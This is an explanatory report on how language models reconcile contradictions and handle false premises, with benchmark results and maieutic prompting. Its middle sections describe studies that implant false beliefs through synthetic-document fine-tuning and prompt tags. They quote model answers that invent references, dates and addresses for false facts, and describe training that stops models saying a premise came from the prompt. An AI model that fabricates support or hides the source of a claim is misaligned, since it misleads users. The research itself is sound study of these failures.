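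The two tests were about equally hard for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its thinking-mode percentages correspond to 122 successes, 34 explanations that were coherent but ineffective, 33 that were effective but incoherent, and 6 that failed both tests. Thinking increased its effective explanations from 143 to 155, but those that contradicted p also rose from 22 to 33, so it gained only one success. For someone writing a necessity-style prompt, an effective but incoherent answer is the more misleading failure. The premise follows from the explanation, but only because the model has dropped the knowledge that the premise was supposed to fit.

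### Thinking helps, but longer thinking goes with failure

Thinking mode raised every model's success rate, and the average rose from 31% to 44%. Within thinking mode, however, doubling the length of the output was associated with 44% lower odds of success, equivalent to a drop from a 50% chance to about 36%. The regression behind this estimate controls for the model and for the share of annotators who had called the pair contradictory.

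The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. The first compares the same models on the same pairs with and without a chain of thought, while the second compares long chains of thought with shorter ones. Similarly, students do better in a maths exam when they are allowed scrap paper, even though the questions on which they use the most are often the ones they get wrong.

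Controlling for the model is very important here because length would otherwise mostly reflect which company made the model. The Qwen models averaged about 4,900 to 6,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, while the GPT-5.6 models averaged fewer than 200.

The control for difficulty is weaker. The share of annotators who saw a contradiction indicates how hard a pair is for people, but a particular model may struggle with a pair that most people find easy. It would then write more and fail more often, without the length causing the failures. The experimenters did not assign answer lengths, so the result is an association. To test whether extra reasoning does harm, they could stop a model after its first candidate in a random half of the trials and compare the scores.

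Chan and colleagues suggest that the models may be "overthinking". In two of their examples, Qwen models had a promising explanation after 6% or 7% of the text, then spent thousands of tokens redrafting and rechecking it. The judge passed both final explanations, so these examples show wasted effort but no harm. In another example, a small Gemma model paraphrased h incorrectly early in its reasoning and never corrected the mistake. Such early misreadings could also help explain why thinking mode made eight of the 13 models slightly less coherent.

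### How reliable the judge is

All these scores depend on the judge. Its labels matched the majority on 94% of pairs where at least 80 of the 100 annotators agreed, and on 75% of all pairs. Chan and colleagues also tested it on explanations that sounded relevant but reconciled nothing, and it accepted 2% of the model-written ones and 6% of the human-written ones. When GPT-5.6 Sol replaced it as judge, the best success rate was 61.7%, and thinking still helped every model. The second judge was stricter about coherence and usually more lenient about effectiveness, so the overall scores changed less between judges than the separate scores for coherence and effectiveness.

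Two authors independently assessed 104 explanations. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.43. The judge's agreement with each of them was 0.39 and 0.37. The judge therefore agreed with each author almost as much as they agreed with each other, but the two authors often disagreed about what counts as a success.

The human raters gave the same verdict on 79 explanations, and the judge matched 82% of those verdicts. Because most of the explanations failed, a judge that rejected everything would have matched 78%. The published precision and recall imply that the raters passed 17 explanations and the judge passed 21, with only 12 in common. Part of the mismatch may arise because the raters had to say whether an explanation was "coherent and plausible", while the judge only had to say whether it contradicted p. Either way, the judge's scores are better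 for comparing models than for deciding whether any one explanation works.

### Training a model on the task

A signal this noisy might still be useful for training. Chan and colleagues tried it with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and receives a numerical reward for each. Qwen3.5-2B wrote eight explanations for each pair in non-thinking mode, and the judge's labels determined the reward:

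- −1 if e contradicted p, or if p and e together contradicted h.
- 0 if e was coherent but left h open.
- 0.5 if e succeeded and p neither entailed nor contradicted it.
- 1 if e succeeded and p entailed it.

In strict logic, no explanation could earn the top reward. If p entails e, and p and e together entail h, then p alone entails h and there was no contradiction to resolve. The labels are looser than strict entailment, so an explanation can narrowly qualify. Suppose e has a 70% chance of being true given p, h has a 70% chance given both, and h cannot be true without e. Then h has a 49% chance given p, which is just low enough to count as "most likely false". The top reward therefore tends to go to explanations that p already suggests, which should discourage far-fetched explanations but may also discourage useful new ideas.

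The trained models then tried to solve detective stories, again in non-thinking mode. On the 191 puzzles of True Detective, accuracy rose from 22.5% to between 23.2% and 24.6%, depending on a training setting. On 250 murder mysteries from a benchmark called MuSR, it rose from 38.4% to between 40.5% and 43.5%. With thinking turned on, the untrained model scored 25.7% on True Detective and 57.2% on MuSR.

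The best gain on True Detective is about four puzzles, and the best gain on MuSR is roughly a quarter of the gain from thinking. The pilot had no comparison model trained on the same pairs with a different reward, so practice in following instructions could account for some of the improvement. The results support only what the paper calls the experiment, a proof of concept.

### A good score for an invented fact

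GPT-5.6 Sol reconciled the statements about the clay pots by saying that the group's pot had worn out several times and that they had used a new one each time. The explanation passes both tests, although nothing in p mentions a worn-out pot. In another pair, according to p, Ellison, like Hemingway, equates becoming an artist with becoming a man, while according to h, they make the comparison in different ways. Sol replied that Ellison approaches it through racial identity while Hemingway emphasises courage and self-reliance. This explanation would get the same score whether it is sound criticism or nonsense.

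The prompt also makes inventions hard to recognise. It requires a single sentence that reads as a natural continuation of p, which discourages hedges such as "perhaps". Someone who later finds the sentence in a memo may take it for a fact, even though everyone involved in the experiment knows it is a hypothesis.

An older task shows what the score is missing. Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning*, gave models two observations and asked them to choose the more plausible of two explanations. Jenny goes to work leaving a window slightly open, and comes home to a mess. A thief may have climbed in. The best explanation, on their definition, is the one that is most probable given both observations. If e is the explanation and O₁ and O₂ are the earlier and later observations, Bayes' rule gives:

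P(e | O₁, O₂) ∝ P(O₂ | e, O₁) × P(e | O₁)

The first factor is how likely the explanation makes the outcome, and the second is how likely the explanation was beforehand. With p as O₁ and h as O₂, the effectiveness test checks that the first factor is high. The coherence test only excludes explanations that conflict with p. Cassie might buy coffee every day because she is a spy and her cover story requires it. That reconciles the statements as well as the office chore does, but it is much less likely. (The judge's instructions define a contradiction as something most likely false given p, which, if taken literally, would exclude the spy. It would also exclude the chore, since most people who hate coffee have no such duty.)

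Bhagavatula and colleagues also show why the two observations have to be considered together. In their example, Carl goes to a shop desperate for flour tortillas and leaves very frustrated. A rude cashier is more likely than the tortilla selection to frustrate an average customer, but given what Carl wanted, the better explanation is that the shop only had corn tortillas. A model that considers his errand and his mood separately may choose the cashier. The results date from 2019 and are now of historical interest only. The best model chose the correct explanation 68.9% of the time, compared with 91.4% for people. When models had to write an explanation themselves, human raters accepted 45% of the best model's explanations and 96% of those written by people.

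*UNcommonsense Reasoning* (2023) moved from ordinary outcomes to unlikely ones. In one example, Cameron tries sushi for the first time and really dislikes it, but wants to stay and eat more. A possible explanation is that he doesn't want to disappoint his partner, who was excited about sharing the meal. The explanation only has to make the outcome more probable, so one that raises its probability from 1% to 10% would count. That explanation would fail the effectiveness test, since h would still most likely be false. Researchers still use the dataset, and *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of abduction in language models, includes a prompt for it that asks for a plausible explanation that makes the outcome more likely. None of these tasks requires the explanation to be necessary for the outcome.

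Chan and colleagues anticipate the objection that their score ignores other qualities of a good explanation. They divide abduction into generating candidate explanations and selecting among them, and say they test only the first. In real applications, they would expect someone to check the candidates against other sources before choosing. They add that the criteria for choosing can conflict, since a novel scientific hypothesis may have little evidence yet. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but someone who sends a necessity-style prompt usually gets the candidates as the answer, and no one selects among them unless the user does.

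### Why people accept such explanations

Readers may not notice the missing stage, because people also prefer explaining an inconsistency to making the smallest repair. In a study published in 2011 and described in *Domino effects in causal contradictions* (2015), Khemlani and Johnson-Laird told participants that anyone bitten by a viper dies, and that someone was bitten but did not die. The smallest repairs are to conclude that the bite is not always deadly or that the viper did not bite this person. Participants were more likely to say that the person had received an antidote or was wearing heavy clothing. They still preferred such explanations when they could compare all four options. *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025) argues that people do this because explanations guide future action more clearly than merely adjusting beliefs does.

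People also give up more beliefs than consistency requires. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird used short stories in which David puts a book on a shelf, the shelf collapses and a vase breaks. When participants were told that the first event had not happened, they accepted the later events only 25% of the time, compared with 89% for unrelated events. The researchers count this as evidence against the view that people change as few beliefs as possible. Rejecting the later events may also be sensible, since a shelf is less likely to collapse if nobody puts anything on it. So two readers who accept the same premise in a necessity-style prompt may keep different background knowledge.

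Legrenzi and Johnson-Laird (2005) found that people who evaluated explanations for inconsistencies rated a cause together with its effect as more probable than the cause alone. This is a mistake, because the cause happens whenever both happen. A model that adds detail to a reconciliation may therefore make it more convincing but less probable.

Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2012), in *Hidden conflicts*, reported five studies in which people found inconsistencies harder to detect after explaining them. But Williams, Walker and Lombrozo, in *Explaining increases belief revision in the face of (many) anomalies*, reported that explaining can make learners more willing to revise their beliefs, at least when there are many anomalies. Participants in both papers produced their own explanations, so neither effect may occur when people read a model's explanation. It still seems prudent to write down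 the original conflict before asking a model to resolve it.

### Getting a necessary condition from several candidates

A user can carry out part of the missing stage by asking for several explanations and looking for what they have in common. Suppose a model offers three for Cassie: she buys coffee for her co-workers, she buys a cup to use a café's Wi-Fi and then leaves it on the table, or she puts the grounds on her compost heap. In all three, she doesn't drink the coffee.

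That condition is not necessary, because Cassie could hate coffee but buy it every day and force it down for the caffeine. A weaker condition, that something other than enjoyment leads her to buy coffee, covers this case too. It is necessary if we assume that something must lead her to buy coffee every day and that someone who hates coffee does not enjoy it.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect several explanations that are as different from each other as possible.
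2. Write down what they share.
3. Suppose that the shared statement is false, and look for a way in which p and h could still both be true.
4. If there is one, weaken the statement or add an assumption that excludes the new case, and return to step 3. If there seems to be none, try to derive the statement from p, h and the knowledge held fixed.

Step 3 is needed because, as with the sailor who found no race, the list may be incomplete. (Maieutic prompting, which asks a model to explain an answer both as true and as false, uses a similar reversal.)

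*Reasoning about possibilities* provides a harder case. People hear that a pilot who falls from a plane dies, and that this pilot fell but did not die. Their explanations include that the plane was on the ground, that he landed in a deep snowdrift, and that he was already dead. The first two share a survivable landing, but the third does not. We can find an informative condition that must hold only by adding assumptions. If we assume he was alive when he fell, that rules out the third explanation, but a survivable landing still isn't necessary, because surgeons might have saved him after a landing that would otherwise have killed him. We can conclude only that his injuries did not kill him, which adds little to the original statement. If we also assume he received no treatment, the landing must have been survivable without it, which an investigator could check against the height of the fall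 and the state of the ground.

No experiment has tested whether models can follow this procedure reliably. Step 3 requires the skill that Chan and colleagues measured, but adds a restriction. Even without that restriction, their best model failed on 37% of the pairs, by the judge's count. So when a model fails to find another explanation, that is weak evidence that none exists, and calling a condition necessary requires the derivation in step 4.

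## When a false premise leads a model to invent support

Someone who asks "Why did the mayor resign?" takes for granted that the mayor resigned. Linguists call an assumption like this a presupposition. If it is false, every direct answer repeats the mistake.

A prompt that asks what would have to be true for a claim to hold makes clear that the claim is a supposition. A question with a false presupposition can call for much the same reasoning without making that clear, so a model may invent facts to fit the premise.

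### Three responses to one false premise

Most cakes bake at about 350°F. Suppose a user asks, "Why do professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F?" The model has three options:

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Reject the premise | "They don't. Most cakes bake at about 350°F." |
| Suppose it openly | "Most cakes bake at about 350°F. If 450°F were standard, cakes would have to be thin enough for the middle to set before the outside burned." |
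| Accept it and supply facts that fit | "Bakers use 450°F because their cakes are thin, so the middle sets before the outside burns." |

The second and third answers contain the same idea about thin cakes. The second uses "if this were so" and "would have to be", so it doesn't assert the premise, whereas the third uses "because" and asserts both the premise and the reason. A prompt can steer the model towards the second answer by asking "Suppose cakes were baked at 450°F. What would have to be true?", or towards the third by asking it to "Explain why cakes are baked at 450°F". A model that just follows the latter instruction has no obvious place to object.

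Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, give a full-length example of the third response. They had a language model write conversations that treat 450°F as correct, to train another model. In one of them, the assistant explains the temperature by microscopic changes in protein and starch, calls it scientifically validated, and lists a textbook and a culinary school's manual as references. The answer reads like expert advice, and a reader could not tell from its tone that the support was invented.

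Which response is best depends on the user. Rejection alone is useless to a novelist who wants a world with hotter ovens, but someone about to bake a cake needs the correction. The second answer in the table serves both at the cost of one extra sentence. (Flag and Reason obtains that sentence in a separate turn.)

### Trial evidence for implausible treatments

A false premise is harder to reject when the prompt also supplies evidence for it. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with MedCounterFact, a dataset of questions that ask a model to compare treatments using randomised controlled trials included in the prompt. The researchers replaced the real treatments in both the questions and the trials with four types of substitute, ranging from unknown words to toxic substances, so a trial that favoured a real drug could appear to favour a poison.

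The frontier models that Mo and colleagues tested overwhelmingly accepted this evidence at face value, even when it was dangerous or implausible, and gave confident answers without caveats. The researchers conclude that the models arguably put too much weight on staying faithful to the supplied context.

The prompt contained the support, so these models did not need to invent any, and the result concerns accepting a false premise rather than embellishing one. How wrong the answers were is also debatable, because "In these trials, the first substance worked better" may be an accurate reading of the prompt. But the answer does not say that the substance is a poison, or that the model has no information about it.

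The result seems to differ from that of Sun and colleagues, who found that GPT-5.2 resisted absurd passages much better than plausible ones. But they told the model to rely on its own knowledge, whereas MedCounterFact requires a judgement based on the trials. A model may be able to recognise an absurd claim and still not mention it when its task is to use the evidence. This is only a possible explanation, because the two studies used different questions. It suggests asking whether the evidence is credible before asking what follows from it.

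### Training the premise into the model

In the studies so far, the false premise came from the prompt and the model's background knowledge stayed as it was. Slocum and colleagues changed the background knowledge itself, through what they call synthetic document fine-tuning:

1. They wrote a "universe context", several paragraphs describing a world in which the false fact is true, with supporting details and consequences.
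2. A language model wrote and revised about 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers.
3. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web documents and continued training a finished chat model on the mixture, usually Llama 3.3 70B.

The first step settles which other beliefs stay fixed. Slocum and colleagues ask, for example, whether the length of the year would change if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, or whether something would preserve it. One purpose of the universe context is to answer such questions in advance, so the model learns the premise together with some of the explanations that reconcile it with those beliefs.

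They used 24 false facts, grouped by how strongly each conflicts with what a model already knows:

| Category | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air and uses it to seal its own cracks. |
| Event before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | In 2022, Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights. (They rejected it.) |
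| Event after the cutoff | 5 | An uprising against the Assad government in December 2024 failed. |

To find out how deeply a model held a fact, the researchers ran three groups of tests. In the first, the model had to use the fact without being reminded of it. The model trained on hot cakes, for instance, had to program a smart oven, advise on safety in commercial bakeries and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The second group challenged the belief. They told the model that it had just been trained on something false, asked it to find the error in a passage containing the fact, or had another model argue against it for four turns. The third group examined the model's internal activations.

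For comparison, they also tried the most effective of 20 system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) and a technique that edits stored associations directly. The editing technique performed poorly throughout. Prompting and fine-tuning both got models to use the false facts in indirectly related tasks. Under pressure, models often abandoned prompted facts but mostly kept fine-tuned ones, except for some of the egregious facts. The model trained on inverse-cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

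More reasoning did not help much. The researchers gave a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B up to about 1,200 tokens to think critically and look for contradictions, but it changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one chain of thought, it acknowledged that 350°F is common advice but still chose 450°F. Slocum and colleagues suggest that reasoning training may not reward models for questioning what they firmly believe, in which case a model trained differently might do better.

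### What the activations can show

For the internal tests, the researchers trained probes (simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input) to separate ordinary true statements from false ones. On the fine-tuned models, the probes mostly classified the implanted facts as true and the facts they had replaced as false, though egregious facts were again the exception.

But the probes gave much the same result for facts stated only in a system prompt, even though models often dropped those facts when challenged. This kind of probe therefore cannot distinguish a lasting belief from a premise the model has accepted temporarily.

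A stricter test looked for any single direction in the activations that separated implanted false facts from true statements. It used a smaller model trained on 20 false and 20 true facts. The probes identified most of the false facts but missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

An implanted fact can be detectable even if the model believes it. Some of the features behind the detection respond to words such as "normal" rather than "surprising", and the synthetic documents happened to contain many words expressing surprise. Another feature responds to hypothetical scenarios, such as a snail crawling around the moon, so the model may represent some implanted facts a little like suppositions, although a single feature is weak evidence for that.

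### Pretending and believing

Slocum and colleagues also told a model, without fine-tuning it, to pretend that a false fact was true. It answered ordinary questions much as a fine-tuned model would, but it did poorly at keeping to the fact when told to scrutinise its own reasoning. In scenarios where a wrong answer would cause real harm, the pretending model followed the falsehood much less often than the fine-tuned one for subtle facts and events before the cutoff. Pretending seems to leave the model's original knowledge available when a wrong answer would do harm.

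Labels had less effect during training. A notice at the top of each document, saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, weakened belief only in the egregious facts. When the researchers instead trained the model on conversations in which it had been told to pretend, it stopped asserting the falsehood once they removed that instruction. They conjecture that this training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers.

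If the same held for prompts, introducing a false premise with "suppose that" would protect a user better than remarking that it is false. The experiments don't test this inference from training to prompting.

### False facts in a prompt

Fine-tuning a model to believe false facts takes a new training run for each fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe any fact placed between special tags in its system prompt. They wanted to test how models behave when they hold particular false beliefs. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on synthetic documents about many false facts, putting each document's fact in the tags before it. They then tested the model on facts it had never seen.

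The paper says that a model believes a fact if it behaves as if it does. Its main measure counts a response only if the response acts on the fact and never names the prompt as the source, even in the chain of thought. A model that writes "the provided facts state that" before using the fact fails. By this report's standards, that failure is closer to good behaviour, because the model tells the reader that the prompt supplied the premise.

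One of their smaller experiments gives rates for something close to the three responses. It covers 80 unseen false facts, with eight answers for each. The percentages in the two middle columns follow from the published ones by subtraction:

| Training | Did not act on the fact | Acted on it and named the prompt | Acted on it without naming the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 22% | 8% |
| 40 facts, 1 document each | 56% | 23% | 21% |
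| 40 facts, 100 documents each | 44% | 28% | 28% |
| 40 facts, 500 documents each | 43% | 25% | 32% |

The match is imperfect because the first group includes unclear answers and a model can name its source without doubting it. Still, the untrained model usually didn't act on the false fact, and when it did, it usually said where the fact came from. Training mainly moved answers from the first group to the last.

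The shift was much larger with far more training facts. On simple questions, the share of answers in which the original model acted on an unseen fact without mentioning the prompt was 9%, and it rose to 86% after training on 10,000 facts. Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, acted on the facts about 90% of the time after similar training, but it did so without mentioning the prompt in at most 20% of answers, so most of its apparent belief was closer to openly supposing that the facts were true.

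Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to discourage the small model from naming its source. The reward was 1 if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the tags or the system prompt, and 0 otherwise. This further reduced the mentions, but they acknowledge that the model may have learned only to stop mentioning the prompt. Training a model to sound as if it knows what it has been told risks removing the words that mark a claim as a supposition.

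To look beyond the model's wording, they decoded its intermediate activations into words and counted how many of the ten most prominent meant something like "false" or "mistaken". Just after the model had read a false fact in the tags, the average count was 0.53 for the original model and 0.01 for the trained one, about the same as for a true fact. But training also lowered the count for false statements outside the tags, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34. Part of the change may therefore be a general drop in signs of doubt rather than belief in the particular fact.

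### Squaring the false fact with other knowledge

Both papers include tests in which a model has to reconcile its false fact with something that contradicts it. These tests are the closest to necessity-style prompts, except that the model is supposed to treat the premise as known.

Slocum and colleagues confronted fine-tuned models with outside facts that contradicted the implanted ones. The models kept their beliefs and often found a way to argue for them, though sometimes they wrote only that the matter required a "nuanced understanding", which is vague enough to fit both claims. They followed the false facts much less when a simulated web search returned a full, detailed account of the true ones. However, a search that returned the false account also swayed the original model, so the models may have been deferring to sources more than noticing a contradiction.

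In a published debate about the Kansas vote, the opponent asks the fine-tuned model to "reconcile" the narrow 52–48% result with its immediate legal consequences. There is little to reconcile, since an amendment has the same legal force whether it passes narrowly or easily. The model repeats details from its training, such as the high rural turnout, and adds that the campaign had planned its legal strategy in advance, which the universe context doesn't mention. The opponent had also asked how the result could have been called a decisive victory, and the model accepted that false premise too, although it had never called the result decisive.

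A model that had the same false story only in its system prompt also began by inventing explanations. After more pressure, it apologised and said it had been forcing a narrative that didn't add up. It had learned nothing new about the vote, and it still didn't give the real result. Challenging a false story only for sounding odd can make a model back down without correcting it.

Sutradhar and Roger included similar questions. In one, the false fact is that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. The question points out that official sources name Ottawa as the capital and place New York on the Atlantic coast, then asks how the model reconciles this with the Himalayan version. On questions that assumed the true facts, their trained model stuck to the false fact more often than the original model did, but less often than models fine-tuned on that one fact.

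They also published a random sample of the answers that acted on the fact without naming the prompt, so the sample illustrates this kind of answer but doesn't show how common it is.

In the first, the false fact is that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. The user points out that Apple's own history page gives the place and year as Cupertino, 1976. A trained version of OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, replies that the confusion stems from a "well-documented" rebranding in 2006, when Apple began to call its Cupertino site its global headquarters. It supplies a founding day and a street address in Seattle. The reply explains away the history page instead of reconciling it with the premise, and it doesn't address why the page would give 1976. It also mentions that a designer drew the logo for the original Apple Computer in 1977, 18 years before the supposed founding.

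The second example is more instructive because the model comes close to a good answer. The false premise is that Gates and Paul Allen founded Microsoft in Seattle in 1978, and the user mentions registry records of a Microsoft office in Albuquerque from 1975. A trained Llama-3.1-8B replies that Albuquerque was an early operational location and that "founding documents" confirm 1978. If we accept the registry records, the premise implies that whoever used the office in 1975 was not yet the company founded in 1978. Someone could check this necessary condition by asking whose name was on the lease. The model instead presents the condition as history and cites documents it has not seen.

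Something similar happens in an answer about the Titanic, although the question mentions no contradiction. The false fact is that the ship sank near Hawaii in 1925 after hitting a whale. For that to be true, the ship must still have been afloat in 1925 and sailing in the Pacific. When asked how the itinerary would differ from an Atlantic crossing, OLMo-2-7B writes that the Titanic was "reconstructed in 1920" and that its Pacific route began in 1923. Both details describe what would have to be true, but the model states them as facts and adds dates.

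Training on one false fact can also make a model more likely to accept other made-up things as real. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including made-up ones such as the "Ondari River". On average, the original model gave the made-up things a 0.8% probability of being real. The average was 34% across models fine-tuned on a single false fact, and 12% for the model trained to follow the tags. All the models were still about 95% confident that real things were real.

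### Whether explaining a premise makes it more believable

Inventing support might do harm even when everyone knows the premise is hypothetical. In *Social Explanation and Social Expectation*, Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz (1977) had people read clinical case histories and explain an event in the patient's later life. Some participants learned only afterwards that the event was hypothetical, while others knew from the start. In both groups, explaining the event made people rate it as more likely.

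The second group had openly done what a necessity-style prompt asks for, and the label did not fully protect them from the effect. Koehler (1991) reviewed this research in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* and argued that treating a hypothesis as true for the duration of a task is enough to increase confidence in it, even without explaining it. Considering the opposite can reduce the effect.

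The experiments with implanted facts never compare how likely a model rates a premise before and after explaining it, so they do not measure whether explaining it changes that rating. A direct test would ask the model for the probability in separate conversations under four conditions: with no preparation, after explaining why the premise is true, after saying what would have to be true if the premise were, and after writing something of similar length on the same topic without explaining the premise. If the probability rose only after an explanation, discussing the topic could not by itself be the cause.

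A model might show the effect for a simpler reason than people do. Its explanation stays in the conversation and may sway later answers, as an explanation supplied by someone else would. If that is the whole cause, deleting the explanation before asking for the probability should remove the effect. Until someone tests this, it is safer to ask how likely a premise is either before asking the model to explain it or in a new conversation.

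## Arguing for each answer, compared with direct questions and chain of thought

A necessity-style prompt covers only one answer. If the shop's owner asks what would have to be true for her figures to be right, she learns that spending per visitor must have risen by 37.5%. To judge whether the figures are right, she also needs to know what would have to be true if the visitor count were wrong. If visitors still spend £20 each and all sales still take place in the shop, £22,000 of sales means 1,100 visitors, and a door counter that shows 800 must have missed 300 of them, or 27%. The owner can check this by counting visitors at the door for an afternoon.

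Asking a model for the best case for each answer and then judging the cases lets the user compare arguments instead of seeing only one side. This helps because a model that writes toward a conclusion will usually find something to say for it. But at least one of the answers will be false, and the model may invent support for it, so whoever judges the cases has to check their facts as well as their logic.

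### Maieutic prompting

Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Maieutic Prompting*, turned this idea into an algorithm for deciding whether a statement is true. The name refers to Socrates' method of questioning people until their beliefs contradict each other. The algorithm works as follows:

1. The model explains both answers. Given "War cannot have a tie?", it completes "True, because" and, separately, "False, because". In the paper's example of the first, the model writes that a war always has a victor and a loser.
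2. The algorithm checks each explanation against its negation, by asking the model whether each is true. The explanation passes if the model calls one true and the other false.
3. An explanation that fails becomes a new question, and the model argues for and against it in the same way. It might write, for instance, that a war doesn't always have a victor because some wars end in a truce.
4. After two rounds, the algorithm discards any branch that ends in an explanation that still fails the check.
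5. It gives each remaining statement and each logical link a weight.
6. A solver decides which statements to accept, including the original one, so that the total weight of the satisfied constraints is as high as possible. This is the weighted maximum satisfiability problem, or weighted MAX-SAT.

The negation check catches a basic inconsistency. The model that Jung and colleagues used output "true" both for the statement that one comes before zero and for the statement that one comes after zero, so its answers gave little information about either. An explanation also passes the check if the model outputs "false" for it and "true" for its negation, and the solver then gets a constraint that the explanation is false.

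There are two kinds of weight. Belief measures how firmly the model holds an explanation E:

- belief(E) = [p(true | E) − p(true | not E)] / [p(true | E) + p(true | not E)]

Here p(true | E) is the probability that the model answers "true" when asked about E. If that is 0.9 for E and 0.1 for its negation, the belief weight is 0.8. Consistency measures how closely an explanation goes with the answer A that it was meant to support, given the question Q:

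- consistency(E, A) = p(E | Q, A) / [p(E | Q, A) + p(E | Q, not A)]

If the model is three times as likely to write E after "False, because" as after "True, because", the consistency weight is 0.75. An explanation that is equally likely after either gets 0.5 rather than 0, so even an irrelevant remark counts slightly in favour of the answer it was written for. Such remarks cancel out if both answers have the same number of them, but pruning can leave one answer with more.

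### Captain Kirk and Star Wars

One of the paper's examples is the false statement that Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars. The model explains "false" by writing that he is a character in Star Trek. The explanation for "true" below, and all the numbers, are invented for illustration. Suppose both explanations pass the negation check, so the algorithm stops there with four constraints:

| Constraint | Weight |
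|---|---|
| He is a Star Trek character. | 0.80 |
| If he is a Star Trek character, he is not in Star Wars. | 0.75 |
| He commands a starship. | 0.90 |
| If he commands a starship, he is in Star Wars. | 0.55 |

The solver can accept or reject each of the two explanations and can answer "true" or "false", which gives eight combinations. If it rejects an explanation, it loses that explanation's belief weight, but the matching "if" constraint counts as satisfied because its condition no longer holds.

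| Explanations accepted | Score for "false" | Score for "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.45 | 2.25 |
| Only "Star Trek character" | 2.10 | 1.35 |
| Only "commands a starship" | 1.65 | 2.20 |
| Neither | 1.30 | 1.30 |

The best combination accepts both explanations and answers "false", scoring 0.80 + 0.75 + 0.90 = 2.45. Answering "true" scores 0.80 + 0.90 + 0.55 = 2.25. The model gives a higher belief weight to Kirk commanding a starship than to his being a Star Trek character, but both facts can be accepted under either answer, so their belief weights don't favor either one. The difference of 0.20 comes from the links, because commanding a starship is a poor reason to place someone in Star Wars.

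Belief matters when it is low enough for the solver to reject an explanation. If the belief weight for "Star Trek character" were 0.50, "false" would score at most 2.15. The solver could still reach 2.20 for "true" by rejecting that explanation, so "true" would win.

Both links run from an explanation to an answer, so the algorithm compares sufficient explanations. A necessary condition needs a link in the other direction. If Kirk is part of Star Wars, he must appear in at least one Star Wars work. Suppose this link has a weight of 1, and the model's belief that he appears in none has a weight of 0.85. "False" satisfies both new constraints, so its score rises to 4.30. "True" can satisfy only one, so its score is at most 3.25. The lead of "false" grows from 0.20 to at least 1.05. Jung and colleagues did not try this, but it shows how the answer to a necessity-style prompt could enter the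 same calculation.

### How much arguing for both answers contributed

Jung and colleagues tested the method on three sets of true-or-false questions. One of them, CREAK, combines common sense with facts about particular people and things. Its contrast set contains pairs of similar statements with opposite answers. Every method used the same model and the same six worked examples.

| Method | What the model does | CREAK development set | CREAK contrast set |
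|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Answers at once | 60.3% | 55.2% |
| Chain of thought | Reasons, then answers | 64.8% | 59.4% |
| Self-consistency | Writes 20 chains of thought; the majority answer wins | 70.5% | 64.8% |
| Generated knowledge | Writes 20 pieces of background knowledge and uses them to answer | 75.4% | 68.2% |
| Maieutic prompting | Argues for both answers; a solver decides | 85.2% | 77.4% |

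The wording of the prompts doesn't fully account for the 85.2%. In these runs, the consistency weights were replaced by a verifier, a separate model trained on labelled examples of natural language inference. Each entailment or contradiction it found became a constraint with a weight of 1. In the Kirk example, "false" would win by 2.70 to 1.90 if the verifier found that being a Star Trek character contradicts being in Star Wars, and that commanding a starship neither entails nor contradicts it. The verifier could also compare explanations from different branches, which the consistency weights cannot do.

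The researchers measured what each part of the method contributed on 402 commonsense questions from another dataset, Com2Sense. The full method got 72.5% right, compared with 61.4% for self-consistency. Replacing the verifier with the original consistency weights lowered the method's accuracy by about 7 points, to 65.6%. In the paper's closest test of arguing for each answer, they kept the verifier but had the model write its explanations without being given an answer to defend, as in chain of thought. Accuracy fell to 68.4%, which is 4 points below the full method, or about 16 questions.

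The model was text-davinci-001, an early version of GPT-3. A consistency check could help such an inconsistent model a lot, but it may help newer models less. The gain also depended on the questions. On StrategyQA, whose questions need several steps of reasoning, maieutic prompting scored 60.7% and chain of thought scored 58.2%.

### Direct answers and chain of thought on newer models

For current models, the broadest comparison on explanatory tasks comes from Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *AbductionBench*. They gave eight models tasks from 27 datasets that call for abduction. For the 21 datasets that present all the evidence at the start, they compared a prompt for a direct answer with one that also asked for written reasoning. Chain of thought mostly helped when a model had to chain premises together, as in the NeuLR dataset, and often hurt when it had to propose an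 explanation freely. UNcommonsense, the dataset of unlikely outcomes with the reluctant sushi eater, is of the second kind:

| Model | NeuLR, direct | NeuLR, chain of thought | UNcommonsense, direct | UNcommonsense, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59% | 65% | 79% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69% | 66% | 71% | 70% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 54% | 71% | 66% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 53% | 67% | 75% | 63% |
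| Gemma-4-E4B | 30% | 64% | 73% | 69% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 28% | 62% | 64% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 13% | 68% | 49% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 3% | 37% | 35% | 19% |

No model improved on UNcommonsense, though the two at the top of the table barely changed. Each dataset contributed only 50 questions, with three answers to each, so differences of a few points mean little. The Qwen models also often failed to complete the chain-of-thought task, and their scores cover only the answers they completed.

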